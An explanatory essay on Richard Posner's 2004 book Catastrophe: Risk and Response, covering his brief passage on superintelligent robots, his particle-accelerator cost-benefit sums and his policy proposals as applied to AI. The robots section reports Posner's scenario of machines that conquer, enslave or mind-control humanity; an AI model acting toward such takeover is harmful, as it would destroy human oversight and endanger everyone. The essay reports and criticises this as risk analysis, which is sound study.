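# Richard Posner on superintelligent machines in Catastrophe: Risk and Response (2004)

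## What Posner wrote about superintelligent machines

Richard Posner (1939–2026) was an American judge and legal scholar who helped found law and economics, the field that uses economic theory to explain and assess legal rules. He joined the University of Chicago's law faculty in 1969, and in 1973 he published *Economic Analysis of Law*, the textbook that much of the field builds on. President Ronald Reagan appointed him to the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit in 1981. He stayed until 2017, served as chief judge from 1993 to 2000, and wrote about 3,300 opinions, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Law School Mourns the Passing of Richard A. Posner* (2026). His opinions ranged from conservative to liberal, and he called his approach pragmatic, according to Sudhin Thanawala in ABC News' *Richard Posner, prolific legal scholar and outspoken appeals court judge* (2026).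 He died on November 10, 2026, at 87.

Margaret Atwood's 2003 novel *Oryx and Crake* prompted Posner to write *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (Oxford University Press, 2004), Rosen (2004) reports in *Risky Business*, his review for Slate. The novel imagines the extinction of humanity in a near future of bioterrorism and uncontrolled technology. The book's four chapters cover what the catastrophic risks are, why so little is being done about them, how to evaluate them, and how to reduce them. In the opening chapter, *What are the catastrophic risks, and how catastrophic are they?*, Posner starts with natural catastrophes such as asteroid strikes and then splits the man-made ones into three groups: scientific accidents, other unintended catastrophes (mainly global warming), and intentional catastrophes such as bioterrorism.

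Posner defines a catastrophic risk as one of very low or unknown probability whose worst case could end advanced civilization or humanity. He compares such risks with ordinary ones by their expected cost, which is the loss from an event multiplied by its probability. His asteroid example uses a British task force's estimate of a 1 in 250,000 chance each year of a collision that kills 1.5 billion people. He values each life at $2 million for the sake of argument, which makes the loss $3,000 trillion and the expected cost $12 billion a year. NASA was spending $3.9 million a year on cataloguing the objects that might hit Earth.

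Strong AI is a machine with general intelligence at or above the human level, unlike a program for a single task such as chess. Superintelligence is machine intelligence far above the human level. Posner's own phrase was "superintelligent robots".

### The passage on robots

Posner's argument about machines is brief. *Anti-Prognostication*, Michael Stone's 2005 book note for the University of Miami Law Review, gives the fullest account of it, and all of Stone's page references for the argument are to page 41 or 42 of Posner's 322-page book. The steps below are therefore mostly Stone's paraphrase. Other reviewers quote the most vivid line directly.

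Posner classes superintelligent robots with scientific accidents rather than terrorism. The same class includes an accident in a particle accelerator, self-replicating nanomachines, and genetically modified plants and animals. Accidents of this kind are unintended harms from research that people pursue for other reasons.

Posner begins with genetically modified salmon, which can escape into the wild, where they may outcompete the native salmon and destroy them. He suggests that robots with artificial intelligence could one day be superior to humans in the same Darwinian sense. The comparison doesn't require malice, because the modified salmon harm the native ones simply by doing better in the same water.

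Posner then turns to chess, which he calls "modeled on war". He writes that robots "several generations from now may be able to beat any nation in a war". Stone notes that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 games to 2.5 in 1997. Posner concedes that the analogy is imperfect, since chess players face no resource constraints and have only a limited number of possible moves. Stone adds a flaw that Posner missed. Both chess players can see the whole board, while armies fight with partial and unequal information, so poker is a closer model. The poker programs of the time were still far from able to challenge an expert at no-limit poker.

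Reviewers remembered Posner's account of what happens after the robots win. The robots "may kill us, put us in zoos, or enslave us", in the words that Rosen quotes. They might also use mind-control technologies to remove any possibility of revolt, as in *The Matrix*, the 1999 film in which machines keep humanity captive in a simulated world.

The salmon and the chess game don't fit together very well, because the fish suggest displacement without intent, whereas a war needs an opponent with aims. In Stone's paraphrase, a robot might also be programmed with an algorithm capable of enslaving or destroying the human race, which sounds more like somebody's weapon than an accident. In *The End of the World As We Know It?*, a review for the Harvard Crimson, Daniel Hemel describes the robots as turning on their creators. Neither Stone nor Hemel reports Posner giving a reason why robots would fight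 humans or want slaves. So the mechanism amounts to a less capable competitor losing when a more capable one appears.

Stone's account gives Posner's timing only as "several generations from now", which is ambiguous. If Posner meant human generations, he was pointing to the last decades of this century or beyond. If he meant generations of robots, as engineers speak of generations of chips, the wait could be far shorter. Posner argued that the hard part of building a computer with the capability of the human brain is the software, not the hardware.

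Stone doubts this and thinks Posner may be overestimating how hard the software is to write. He cites Alan Turing and Hans Moravec. Turing, the British mathematician, held that the brain is a discrete state machine, meaning that a table of rules could capture every feature of it relevant to thought and a computer could then follow the table. Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, expected computers capable of reasoning by 2030 or 2040. Only Moravec's prediction bears on how long the software will take. Turing's argument, if it is right, shows that someone could write the program, but not whether that would take ten years or three hundred.

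These two are Stone's authorities, and he does not say which AI researchers, if any, Posner relied on. Mises Daily's *Posner's Catastrophes, and Ours* (2006), a hostile libertarian review, lists *The Matrix* and *Terminator 3* among the science fiction that Posner cites. According to the summary of his view in WBUR's *Preparing for Catastrophe* (2005), science fiction leads people to underrate real threats because the disaster in the stories is so often averted. Yet he drew on a film for his picture of machine rule. In August 2004 he was a guest writer on the law professor Lawrence Lessig's blog, in a series of posts that ended with *A Few Closing Thoughts* (2004). One entry, headed "Back to 'The Matrix'", was about the laws of virtual worlds, not robot conquest.

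### Why the machines drop out of the analysis

It is unclear how seriously Posner took this risk. The publisher's description, which the booksellers Labyrinth Books and AbeBooks both carry, lists "conquest by superintelligent robots" among the potential extinction events that "warrant serious thought about assessment and prevention", but the book spends only two pages on the subject.

In *The Big One*, an often exasperated review for the Journal of Economic Literature, Edward Parson (2007) describes how Posner sets aside the risk from superintelligent machines. Posner outlines several risks in each of his four classes, then quickly dismisses most of them for one of two reasons. Some are too small to count as true catastrophes, and Parson lists earthquakes, volcanoes, natural pandemics and biodiversity loss in this group. Others would need decades of scientific advance before they became real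 threats, and Parson places nanomachines and "super-intelligent machines attacking or enslaving humans" here. Posner examines only one risk from each class in detail: asteroids, the accelerator accident, climate change and bioterrorism. Parson adds that Posner's discussion of the dismissed risks reveals a fondness for post-apocalyptic fiction, with an affectionate account of *The Matrix* in the early chapters.

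Parson's account is the better guide to what Posner did with the risk, though the two descriptions conflict less than they seem to. A risk can deserve thought without making a shortlist, and the sentence about robots came from the publisher's marketing copy. A later version of that description, which the bookseller Powell's prints alongside the press reviews, keeps the asteroid, the nanomachines, the smallpox and the accelerator but omits the robots. Other readers shared Parson's impression of the book's priorities. In his review *Thinking about the indeterminate*, Baruch Fischhoff (2005), a psychologist who studies risk, lists the book's subjects as asteroids, abrupt climate change, engineered pandemics and runaway physics experiments, and does not include machines. Mises Daily describes Posner as "disturbed" by the prospect of the robots, but gives the same four topics as those receiving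 the most attention.

Posner dismisses superintelligent machines because they are far off. The size of the loss can't be the reason, since conquest by robots would be as complete a loss as any in the book. Nor can low probability, since Posner works through an accelerator accident to which he assigns, quite arbitrarily, a chance of 1 in 10 million a year, with the cost of human extinction set at $600 trillion. Stone spells out the reasoning for nanomachines: the technology lies in the distant future, so there is plenty of time to learn about it, and people can respond once they know more. Parson puts superintelligent machines in the same category, and the same reasoning presumably applies to them, though Stone reports only the point about software.

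Waiting to learn more is often sensible, since early rules for a technology that nobody understands may well be useless. But the argument for waiting assumes that somebody will do the learning in the meantime and that the warning will come early enough to act on. It also fits poorly with the rest of the book. Posner opens by saying that the number of extreme catastrophes with a more than negligible probability "in this century" is alarmingly great, and a technology that is decades away can still arrive within the century. He also argues, in a line that Fischhoff quotes, that the risks of global catastrophe are growing, "probably rapidly". If science is moving that fast, it is less reassuring that a technology is decades away.

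In *Catastrophe*, a review on his investment blog, Peter McCluskey (2005) praised the survey of risks but was disappointed that Posner "gave little attention to the risks of AI". McCluskey guessed that this was because expertise in law and economics does little for what is more of an engineering problem, one that better laws are unlikely to solve. The guess is reasonable, but there is no firm evidence for it, and the book counts against it. Deflecting an asteroid is an engineering problem too, and Posner had no training in particle physics when he wrote about the accelerator. He insisted that "social control of science cannot be left to the scientists", as Hemel quotes him, so he would hardly have left AI alone because it belonged to the engineers. The reason Parson reports, that the machines were decades off, is enough to explain the lack of attention.

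### Near-gods and extinction

The third chapter of Posner's *Catastrophe* (2004) returns to advanced technology, this time as a possible benefit. Science might destroy humanity, but it might also improve humanity beyond recognition, and a fair comparison of costs and benefits should count both possibilities. The economist David Friedman had described the upside of rapid scientific advance in the twenty-first century as the conversion of humans into "more or less immortal near-gods". Posner refuses to accept the risk of destruction in exchange for that benefit (pp. 148–149).

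He calls the conversion "a dubious plus" and says it is certainly less of a plus than extinction would be a minus. So even someone who thought the two outcomes equally likely should not treat them as cancelling out. He adds that turning people into near-gods might itself be a form of extinction, because of the discontinuity between the two. As evidence, he says we think of early hominids as having died out, not as having become us.

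This clever argument depends on what extinction means. We are descended from some early hominids, so they survived if survival requires only an unbroken line of descent. Posner instead counts a kind of creature as extinct once nothing like it remains, even if it has descendants. Friedman could reasonably reply that the early hominids are all dead, whereas a person who became an immortal near-god would have lived through the change, perhaps with memories and attachments intact. For that person, "extinction" seems a stretch. The hominid comparison works better for a gradual replacement over many generations, in which no individual converts and humans of the old kind stop being born.

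Posner is talking here about altered humans, not robots. But under the same test, a future in which people slowly merged with intelligent machines, peacefully and by choice, could also count as a loss of humanity. He does not draw that conclusion in the passage.

### The timing, seen from late 2026

Posner's decision to set the machines aside depended on a forecast, and 22 years later there is some evidence to check it against. On November 20, 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that in March 2025 models had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled human about an hour. Public models now have the same success rate on new, harder tasks with checkable answers that take a skilled human up to 27 hours, and this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. On November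 25, Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, with a provisional estimate of 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot*.

If Legg is right, something close to strong AI would arrive less than 25 years after Posner's book, within a single human generation. "Several generations", in the human sense, would then be badly wrong about strong AI, while Parson's "decades" would be just about right. Moravec's dates of 2030 or 2040, which Stone held up against Posner in 2005, would look slightly late. None of this settles the claim Posner actually made about war, because METR's tasks are largely software work, success half the time is a modest standard for a soldier, and a machine that matches people at thinking is still some way from one that can defeat any nation.

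But the case for waiting would expire with time even if the forecast was right, and two decades have passed since 2004.

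## The particle-accelerator case: how Posner puts a price on extinction

Posner classed superintelligent robots with scientific accidents, but the accident he analyzed in full was a possible disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a particle accelerator that Brookhaven National Laboratory opened on Long Island in 2000. The collider smashed gold nuclei together so that physicists could study quarks, the particles that make up protons and neutrons, and learn about the earliest history of the universe. Some people worried that the collisions might produce a strangelet, a hypothetical clump of matter containing strange quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack.

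A disaster would require several unlikely conditions to hold at once, which the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent lists in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2002). Stable strange matter must exist, strangelets must be able to carry a negative charge, RHIC's collisions must be able to produce them, and a strangelet must survive while the surrounding matter slows it down. The strangelet would then attract a positively charged nucleus and fuse with it into a larger strangelet, which could then attract the next nucleus. If the charge stayed negative throughout, the Earth would end up as a sphere about 100 metres across. Kent notes that physicists generally find the theoretical arguments against the first three conditions convincing.

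### The sum

Posner sets out the calculation in the book and repeats it in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008). He first treats RHIC as an ordinary public investment with a ten-year life and discounts future sums to present value at 3% a year. He then adds the expected cost of extinction, which is $600 trillion multiplied by a probability of 1 in 10 million, or $60 million a year.

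| | Per year | Present value over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of the research | $250 million | $2.1 billion |
| Construction | paid once | $600 million |
| Running costs | $130 million | $1.1 billion |
| **Balance, ignoring the strangelet** | | **plus $400 million** |
| Expected cost of extinction | $60 million | $500 million |
| **Balance, counting the strangelet** | | **minus $100 million** |

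According to Stone, Posner concluded that RHIC should close, at least temporarily. On these figures, the project breaks even at an annual probability of disaster of about 1 in 12 million, so a slightly lower estimate of the risk would have favored keeping it open.

This calculation is also a poor argument for closing a collider that is already running. Brookhaven had spent the $600 million construction cost by 2004, and closing RHIC would not recover it. Without that cost, each further year of operation brings in $250 million and costs $190 million, including the risk of extinction. Posner's own figures therefore support keeping RHIC open, though they make a better case against building it in the first place.

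### Where the numbers came from

Only the construction and running costs are real budget figures. Posner calls the $250 million in annual benefits a "wild guess", because nobody had tried to put a money value on the experiments. He also thinks it is probably too high, and sees no clear reason why taxpayers should pay to satisfy the curiosity of high-energy physicists. Parson points out that if the benefits are only $200 million a year, RHIC fails the cost-benefit test even without the strangelet risk.

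Posner distrusted large benefits for a general reason, which he called a modest version of the precautionary principle. He argued that people in rich countries gain little happiness from further wealth and spend much of it competing for status, so more consumption is unlikely to be worth any added risk of catastrophe. Parson thinks this may well be right, but complains that Posner never makes the argument precise or says when he is using it.

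Posner's "best guess" of 1 in 10 million falls between the figures of two teams of physicists. Arnon Dar and his colleagues put the risk at no more than 1 in 50 million over RHIC's ten years, or about 1 in 500 million a year. Brookhaven's own committee, under Robert Jaffe, offered several figures, including 1 in 500,000 over the ten years, or 1 in 5 million a year. Parson thinks Posner took this last number from an outdated draft and that the correct one is 1 in 500,000 a year. But Kent's account shows that the 1 in 500,000 covers the whole ten-year run, so Posner converted it correctly.

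The bigger problem is that both teams gave upper limits on the risk. Cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for 4.5 billion years without turning it into strange matter, and astronomers don't see stars being destroyed this way at any significant rate. Observations like these limit how large the risk can be, but as Kent stresses, they are equally consistent with a risk of zero. Posner picked a number between the two teams' upper limits and used it as an estimate. Harvard's experimental high-energy physicists unanimously told Daniel Hemel of The Harvard Crimson that Posner's calculations were not accurate.

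Kent, however, was also critical of the physicists. Multiplied by six billion people, the limit on the chance of catastrophe from Dar's team allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest limit from Jaffe's committee allows 60,000. In the first version of its paper, the committee had described a 1 in 5,000 limit on the chance of destroying the Earth as part of "a comfortable margin of error". It dropped the phrase after Kent objected. Kent drew a comparison with the rules on radiation hazards and argued that the acceptable risk of such a catastrophe is no more than about 1 in a quadrillion a year, even if future generations count for nothing. Under Posner's calculation, RHIC could run at a risk roughly 80 million times larger.

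RHIC had been running safely for four years when the book came out. Posner thought this proved very little, since four safe years are what we would expect from a risk of 1 in 10 million a year. Stepping on a suspected land mine without setting it off would tell you much more. Stone replies that the estimate should still fall under Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. He is right, but how far it should fall depends on what is uncertain. If each collision has only a tiny chance of producing a strangelet, four safe years hardly change the estimate. If we are unsure whether such strangelets are possible at all, and RHIC would readily make them if they were, four safe years are strong evidence that they are not, and the land mine is a fair comparison.

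### A life at $50,000

The $600 trillion is the value of 12 billion lives at $50,000 each. About six billion people were alive at the time, and Posner doubled the number, without a real derivation, as a "crude adjustment" for people not yet born. Kent estimated that 100 quadrillion people might live before the Sun destroys the Earth, and Posner saw that counting them all equally would give the present generation almost no weight. Discounting at market rates instead gives people in the distant future almost no weight. At 5% a year, one death next year outweighs a billion deaths in 500 years.

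The $50,000 figure is stranger, because economists normally use a much higher value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. If someone would pay $70 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk of death, dividing $70 by the risk gives $7 million, the median estimate for American workers in their prime when Posner wrote. He accepted these estimates for ordinary risks, but for probabilities below 1 in a million he cut the value of a life about a hundredfold.

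People pay less to avoid smaller risks, even if the value of a life stays the same. At $5 million a life, a person would pay $5 to avoid a 1 in a million risk and 50 cents to avoid a 1 in 10 million risk. Posner also cuts the value of a life to $50,000, which reduces the 50 cents to half a cent.

Posner gives three reasons, and Parson rejects them all. One is that studies of risky choices don't cover such small risks. Parson replies that they hardly could, with a few dollars or less at stake, and that missing data isn't evidence for a lower value. Posner also argues that people tend to ignore very small risks. But he admits a few paragraphs later that people often exaggerate very small risks that are unfamiliar, uncontrollable or dreaded, and a strangelet is surely all three.

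The last reason is an analogy with large risks. Most people would want far more money to play Russian roulette, with its 1 in 6 chance of death, than multiplying up from small risks would suggest. Posner reasons that if the price per unit of risk changes for very large risks, it may also change for very small ones. Parson answers that the standard models that produce the effect at high risks also give a constant value of life for risks below roughly 1 in 1,000. They don't support a second change at 1 in a million.

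A threshold like this also makes the price of a life depend on the period over which the risk is measured. A probability of 1 in 10 million a year is 1 in a million over RHIC's ten-year life, which is at the threshold, and 1 in 100,000 over a century. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Posner recommends adding up risks over a century to bring distant consequences into focus. If he had done that here, he would have had to use the full value of a life.

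In Posner's defence, he chose the low value to favour RHIC, and the collider failed the test anyway. Parson grants that a normal value would only strengthen the conclusion. Stone doubts, on philosophical grounds, whether there would be any loss if everyone died at once without warning, because nobody would be left to bear it. But the value of a statistical life measures what living people would pay beforehand to avoid dying, so it applies even if nobody survives.

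### Running the sum backwards

For many catastrophes nobody knows the probability. Posner's answer was inverse cost-benefit analysis, which starts from what a government already spends:

*implied probability = annual spending ÷ loss if the catastrophe happens*

If a government spends $1 billion a year to prevent a $100 billion disaster, it is acting as though the disaster had a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year. When independent estimates are much higher than that, Posner takes the gap as a sign that the government is spending too little. The last column below gives astronomers' estimates for the asteroids and Parson's rough judgements for the other two.

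| Catastrophe | Annual spending | Loss | Implied probability per year | Independent estimate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km asteroid, human extinction | $3.9 million | $600 trillion | 1 in 154 million | 1 in 50 million to 1 in 100 million |
| 2 km asteroid, 1.5 billion deaths | $3.9 million | $3,000 trillion | 1 in 769 million | 1 in 250,000 |
| Abrupt global warming, US losses | $1.7 billion | $66.6 trillion | 1 in 39,000 | about 1 in 100,000 to a few in 10,000 |
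| Bioterrorism, 100 million US deaths | $2 billion | $1,000 trillion | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000 |

For warming, Posner's book gives an implied probability of 1 in 388,000. Parson found that an arithmetic error put this figure off by a factor of ten, making the underspending look ten times worse than it was. Posner seems to have repeated the mistake in a talk in Washington in March 2005, because Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* reports the same figure from the talk. Parson adds that Posner counted spending on climate science but left out about $3 billion for energy technology. Including that money and moving the catastrophe a few decades into the future gives an implied probability of about 1 in 10,000, and the spending "might be about right".

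It is also hard to decide what counts as spending on bioterrorism. Reason objects that the $2 billion leaves out military and intelligence work against terrorists and general advances in biotechnology, and guesses that the true total implies a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. But with a loss of $1,000 trillion, those probabilities would imply spending between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, which is a lot to attribute to biodefence.

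Posner's loss estimates don't make sense when compared. An asteroid that kills a quarter of humanity costs five times as much as one that kills everybody, and the deaths of 100 million Americans also cost more than human extinction. This is because Posner reduces the value of a life to $50,000 for the rarest events, but uses $2 million for the smaller asteroid and $7 million for Americans, so the worst outcome has the lowest value per life. Even $2 million is low by official standards, since the US government has valued an American life at $9.1 million or more when judging regulations, according to Insurance Journal (2017).

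### Totals, margins and what to buy

Parson's main technical objection is that the method compares total spending with total loss, when the right amount to spend depends on what the next dollar achieves. He traces the method to the Hand rule, Judge Learned Hand's negligence test, under which people are liable if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. Posner himself had shown decades earlier that the rule gives the best result when it compares marginal costs and benefits.

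The mathematics is short. Suppose that spending *E* lowers the probability *P* of a fixed loss *L*, and that each 1% increase in spending lowers the probability by *a*%. The number *a* is the elasticity. Society wants to minimise the total of its spending and its expected loss, *E + PL*. At the minimum, one more dollar of spending saves exactly one dollar of expected loss, which works out as:

*E ÷ L = a × P*

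So the ratio Posner calculates equals the true probability only if *a* is 1. If extra spending does little good and *a* is 0.1, a government that spends exactly the right amount will seem to underestimate the danger tenfold.

Posner knew this, and in his 2008 chapter he calls the ratio "just a clue". He imagines that spending $2 billion a year cuts the probability of a huge biological attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The remaining expected cost is $100 billion a year, but if no other measure would reduce it, there is no reason to spend more. An article on asteroids in the magazine Resources presents Posner's formula as a rule that spending on prevention should equal the cost of the disaster times its probability, which is the reading he warned against.

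The method can still serve as a rough screen when the gap is enormous. The implied probability for the 2 km asteroid is about 3,000 times too small, so the spending would be right only if extra money had almost no effect on the danger, which is hard to believe when so little was being spent. For abrupt warming, the gap after Parson's corrections is small enough that the elasticity could explain all of it. For RHIC, the method gives nothing useful, because Posner says that nobody was spending anything to prevent a strangelet, which makes the implied probability zero.

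Even if the inverse calculation reliably showed that we should do more, it wouldn't show what to do, because it can't compare a telescope with a rocket, let alone a vaccine with a police power. Parson notes that Posner drops his framework when he proposes remedies. Posner wants a tax on emissions for climate change and limits on civil and scientific liberty for bioterrorism, neither of which mainly involves public spending.

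### One catastrophe at a time

Posner also evaluates each catastrophe separately. In *Averting Catastrophes* (2015), the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck show why this can go wrong even when every number is known. An earlier version of the paper (2014) refers "readers with limited imaginations" to Posner's book for examples of catastrophes.

In their simplest case, two catastrophes are certain to happen at some future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing one costs 35% of consumption, both today and at that date. Society would be willing to give up 40% to prevent either one alone, so each project passes its own cost-benefit test, but preventing only one is better than preventing both. On the paper's scale of welfare, where a number closer to zero is better, preventing neither scores −5, preventing both scores −4.73, and preventing one scores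 −4.62.

Paying for one project makes society poorer, so a second sacrifice hurts more. Preventing the first catastrophe also makes the future richer, so the second catastrophe does less harm to welfare. For both reasons, people who have paid to prevent one catastrophe would give up only 33% of what they have left to prevent the other, less than the 35% it would still cost. In another example with three catastrophes, the best choice is to prevent the second and third but not the first, even though the first looks like the best bargain by itself.

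This does little to weaken Posner's case for tracking asteroids, because tracking costs a few million dollars a year and the ordinary test works well for projects that are tiny compared with the economy. It matters more for deep cuts in emissions, or for a long list of precautions that are each affordable but expensive together.

### What rough numbers are for

Posner admits that the figures he uses for the price of extinction, its probability and the accelerator's benefits are arbitrary, so Rosen asks what purpose the elaborate calculations serve. Healy (2004), in *Invading the Moon*, was disturbed to see Posner apply similar methods to decisions about war even though he plainly knew their limits. Baruch Fischhoff, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, thinks the weakest point comes from the subject itself. He asks how anyone can know that society is doing too little about these risks if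 nobody knows how big they are.

In the RHIC case, a reasonable person could get the answer they wanted by changing either Posner's probability of extinction or the value he puts on a life. Parson calculates that replacing the probability with the smallest ceiling from Jaffe's committee lowers the expected cost of extinction from $500 million to about $10,000. Keeping Posner's probability but using a normal value of life raises it to as much as $50 billion.

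Posner replies that even arbitrary figures can make a decision more reasoned. Parson partly agrees, because the exercise forces people to ask what a collider is worth to society and what danger it poses. Asking those questions is an improvement, since the Jaffe committee assessed the risk without weighing it against the benefits, but it doesn't make the $100 million deficit any more believable.

As a fallback that avoids pricing extinction, Posner suggests simply telling officials that closing RHIC would remove a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying the world, at a cost of $2.1 billion in lost benefits. This is more honest than giving a single net figure, because it leaves the value judgement to Congress or the public. It may not persuade them, though. In the same 2005 talk, Posner complained that a one-in-many-millions chance of destroying the world was not enough to stop federal funding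 for particle physics, according to Resources for the Future's *Environmental Catastrophe and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2005).

The $2.1 billion figure is also too high. It leaves out the $1.1 billion in running costs that ten years without RHIC would save, so the precaution would cost about half as much.

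## Posner's policy proposals and whether they would reach AI

Posner's calculations suggest that governments do too little about catastrophes. In the book's second chapter, *Why so little is being done about the catastrophic risks*, he puts part of the blame on the speed of scientific progress. Scientific and engineering employment in the United States grew by 4.9% a year between 1980 and 2000, more than four times as fast as employment overall. Dangerous technologies also became cheaper and easier to use, which put them within reach of more small nations, terrorist gangs and even lone psychopaths. The federal government was spending about $120 billion a year on research and development, but nobody had estimated how much of that went to protection against catastrophe.

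### Why people neglect catastrophes

Some of Posner's explanations are cultural. Americans know little science but trust it a great deal. He cites surveys in which only a third of adults knew what a molecule is and 39% thought astrology was scientific, and he suggests that most people may value science "merely as another form of magic". Technology has done them so much good that they are slow to see its dangers. False alarms make this worse. During the 1991 Gulf War, the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that oil-field fires could repeat 1816, the "year without a summer". Stone reports that Posner uses the episode to show why people stop listening to predictions of disaster.

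Other explanations are psychological. People find it hard to take an event seriously when it has no historical record. Posner doesn't think this makes them stupid, because attention is limited and needs something to trigger it. He estimates that asteroids kill more people than airline crashes on a long-run average, but people who fear crashes can avoid flying, whereas those who fear asteroids can only ask Congress to act.

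Fischhoff, who works in this field, found that Posner's conclusions often didn't match the research and that Posner gave equal weight to sources of very different quality. Like Parson, Jonathan Wiener (2005) says in his review of the book for the Journal of Policy Analysis and Management that people sometimes exaggerate rare, dreaded risks. So it's hard to predict from psychology alone whether the public would worry too little or too much about superintelligent machines.

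The economic explanation is stronger. Asteroid defense protects every country whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Posner thought the United States would probably build a defense anyway, because it might cost only a few billion dollars over several years. Biotechnology is harder because a country that restricts dangerous research bears the burden itself and may only encourage other countries to take up the same work. AI looks more like biotechnology, since a company or country that slows down may lose its lead, though this comparison is an inference and not Posner's.

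### Why not leave it to the scientists?

Posner thought scientists were the wrong people to put in charge because their "goal is knowledge, not safety" (quoted by Clifford Geertz in The New York Review of Books, 2005). One of his examples is a proposed survey telescope that would have been ideal for finding dangerous asteroids, but its main advocates wanted it for studying remote galaxies. Another is the RHIC collider. Brookhaven itself picked the four physicists who assessed the collider's safety, and their careers arguably stood to gain from its success. They dismissed the possibility of a disaster but hoped the experiment would produce a strangelet.

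According to Fischhoff, he has little more faith in politicians, whom he attacks for half-truths and unwarranted confidence. In his last chapter, *How to reduce the catastrophic risks*, he calls for a larger role for law and the social sciences and complains that the law was contributing very little. He also finds some comfort in the growth of the risks, because if the danger will be greater in several decades than it is today, there is still time to prepare, though he adds that "we must begin."

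Stone says that Posner offered his proposals for discussion, not immediate action. Stone also presents the institutional and educational reforms as remedies for the risk from AI, but the reforms he describes are about courts and lawyers in general. None of the reviewers describes a rule that Posner designed specifically for AI, so applying any of Posner's proposals to AI is an inference.

### A center for catastrophic risk

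Posner proposed a federally funded Center for Catastrophic-Risk Assessment and Response. The center would cover catastrophic risks as a class, so AI would fall within its purpose.

The center would have to decide which risks deserved its time. Wiener points out that we can imagine more catastrophes as we consider lower probabilities, with no obvious place to stop. Posner answers that assessors should set a cutoff and ignore threats below it, because attention is limited too. That is sensible, but it requires at least a rough probability, which he never gave for superintelligent machines. Wiener also warns that preventing one catastrophe can cause another, as when blowing up an asteroid sends several smaller ones towards Earth. Posner acknowledges this problem only briefly.

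When nobody can supply good numbers, Posner suggests a "tolerable windows" approach, in which analysts rule out clearly inadequate and clearly excessive responses and choose something in between. He applies this to RHIC-II, a planned upgrade to Brookhaven's collider with 40 times the luminosity, and so a higher rate of particle collisions. He concludes that Brookhaven should postpone the upgrade while physicists do more research. The equivalent for AI would be to delay a more powerful model until researchers understood the current ones better.

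McCluskey thinks Posner's solutions mostly leave bad incentives in place, and that his proposed center comes closest to fixing them. Its staff would have a reason to persuade people that the risks were real, since their jobs would depend on it. This would help if people are neglecting the risks. But it could also lead to more of the false alarms that Posner blames for public indifference, so there would need to be some way to embarrass the center for its mistakes.

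McCluskey prefers prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as probability estimates. Posner criticized these markets, but McCluskey says Posner attacked only the weakest version, betting on particular terrorist attacks. A market could instead estimate whether invading Iraq would raise or lower deaths from terrorism over many years. Posner also claimed that scientists don't need monetary incentives, which McCluskey finds naive given what Posner says elsewhere about scientists' bias towards their own research. McCluskey has a point, but markets would work poorly for extinction itself, because nobody could collect on a winning bet, and better for earlier warning signs.

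A government might do something similar without creating a new agency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), for example, contains draft language for an executive order that would have the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews federal regulations, convene a working group on catastrophic risks. The draft lists AI and bioengineering alongside pandemics, asteroids and weapons of mass destruction.

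### A science court

Rosen describes Posner's science court as a panel of experts that reviews dangerous government research, while Stone describes something closer to an ordinary trial court, for disputes that depend on science. In Stone's version, judges trained in a physical science would volunteer for the court, and there would be no jury. The judge would sit at a round table with scientists chosen by a neutral procedure, discuss the evidence with them, and then decide the facts alone.

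Fischhoff suggests, cynically, that scientists naturally favor "courts" where they settle their own disputes by their own methods. This objection applies less to Stone's version, in which the judge decides and the scientists only advise. McCluskey still expects the court to favor researchers. He notes that Posner was ambivalent, having seen no convincing evidence that the specialized court for patent appeals did better than the generalist courts before it. McCluskey also argues that special interests came to dominate the patent court. He would keep the existing courts and have them weigh scientific papers by citations and the journal's reputation.

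A science court could hear disputes about AI, but most of the people who understand a company's most advanced model may work for that company, which would make neutral advisers hard to find. A court also usually waits for somebody to bring a case. To prevent a catastrophe, the case would have to come before the harm, so the judge would be ruling on a forecast. Rosen's version reviews projects in advance, without waiting for a case, but it covers only government research and so would miss private AI companies.

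### A board that could say no

Posner's proposal for a federal review board would matter most for AI. The board could forbid any scientific research that poses an "undue risk" to human survival. Posner's main example was the particle accelerator, but Rosen describes the board as covering scientific research of any kind, so it could stop AI development if that counts as research.

Rosen objects that Posner is "addicted to the rule of experts" and has contempt for democratic politics. He argues that how much risk to accept is a question of value that people have to settle through political negotiation. He also thinks few of the proposals have a realistic chance of adoption in America, which is awkward for a self-styled pragmatist, especially one who rejects other people's ideas as unrealistic. Mises Daily argues that the government should stop funding accelerators altogether, since private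 investors would have little reason to build them, and complains that Posner dismissed this idea as "politically unrealistic".

Rosen is right that "undue" involves an unstated value judgment, and expertise in machine learning doesn't help anyone decide what chance of extinction is worth taking for a cure for cancer. But Congress could make that judgment by setting the acceptable level of risk in law, leaving the board to decide whether a project exceeds it. The harder problem with AI is estimating the risk. Experts whose estimates differ by a factor of a thousand would give the board no clear answer, whatever limit Congress chose.

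The board would also need to be able to enforce a ban. Parson thinks this is feasible for accelerators, because they are so large and expensive that the public effectively controls them already. He thinks a ban on the knowledge behind biological weapons would be close to impossible to enforce, because that knowledge is cheap, widely dispersed and useful for medicine. AI has something in common with both. Inspectors could find the enormous data centers needed to train the largest models, but no board could recall the copies of a model once its developer had released it for anyone to download.

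AI also differs from RHIC in being privately funded. Mises Daily asks what libertarians should say if Bill Gates wanted to build his own accelerator, and concedes that he probably shouldn't be allowed to, because the harm would fall on people who never consented. The review otherwise opposes every remedy in the book. The same reasoning would apply to a private company building a machine that might conquer humanity.

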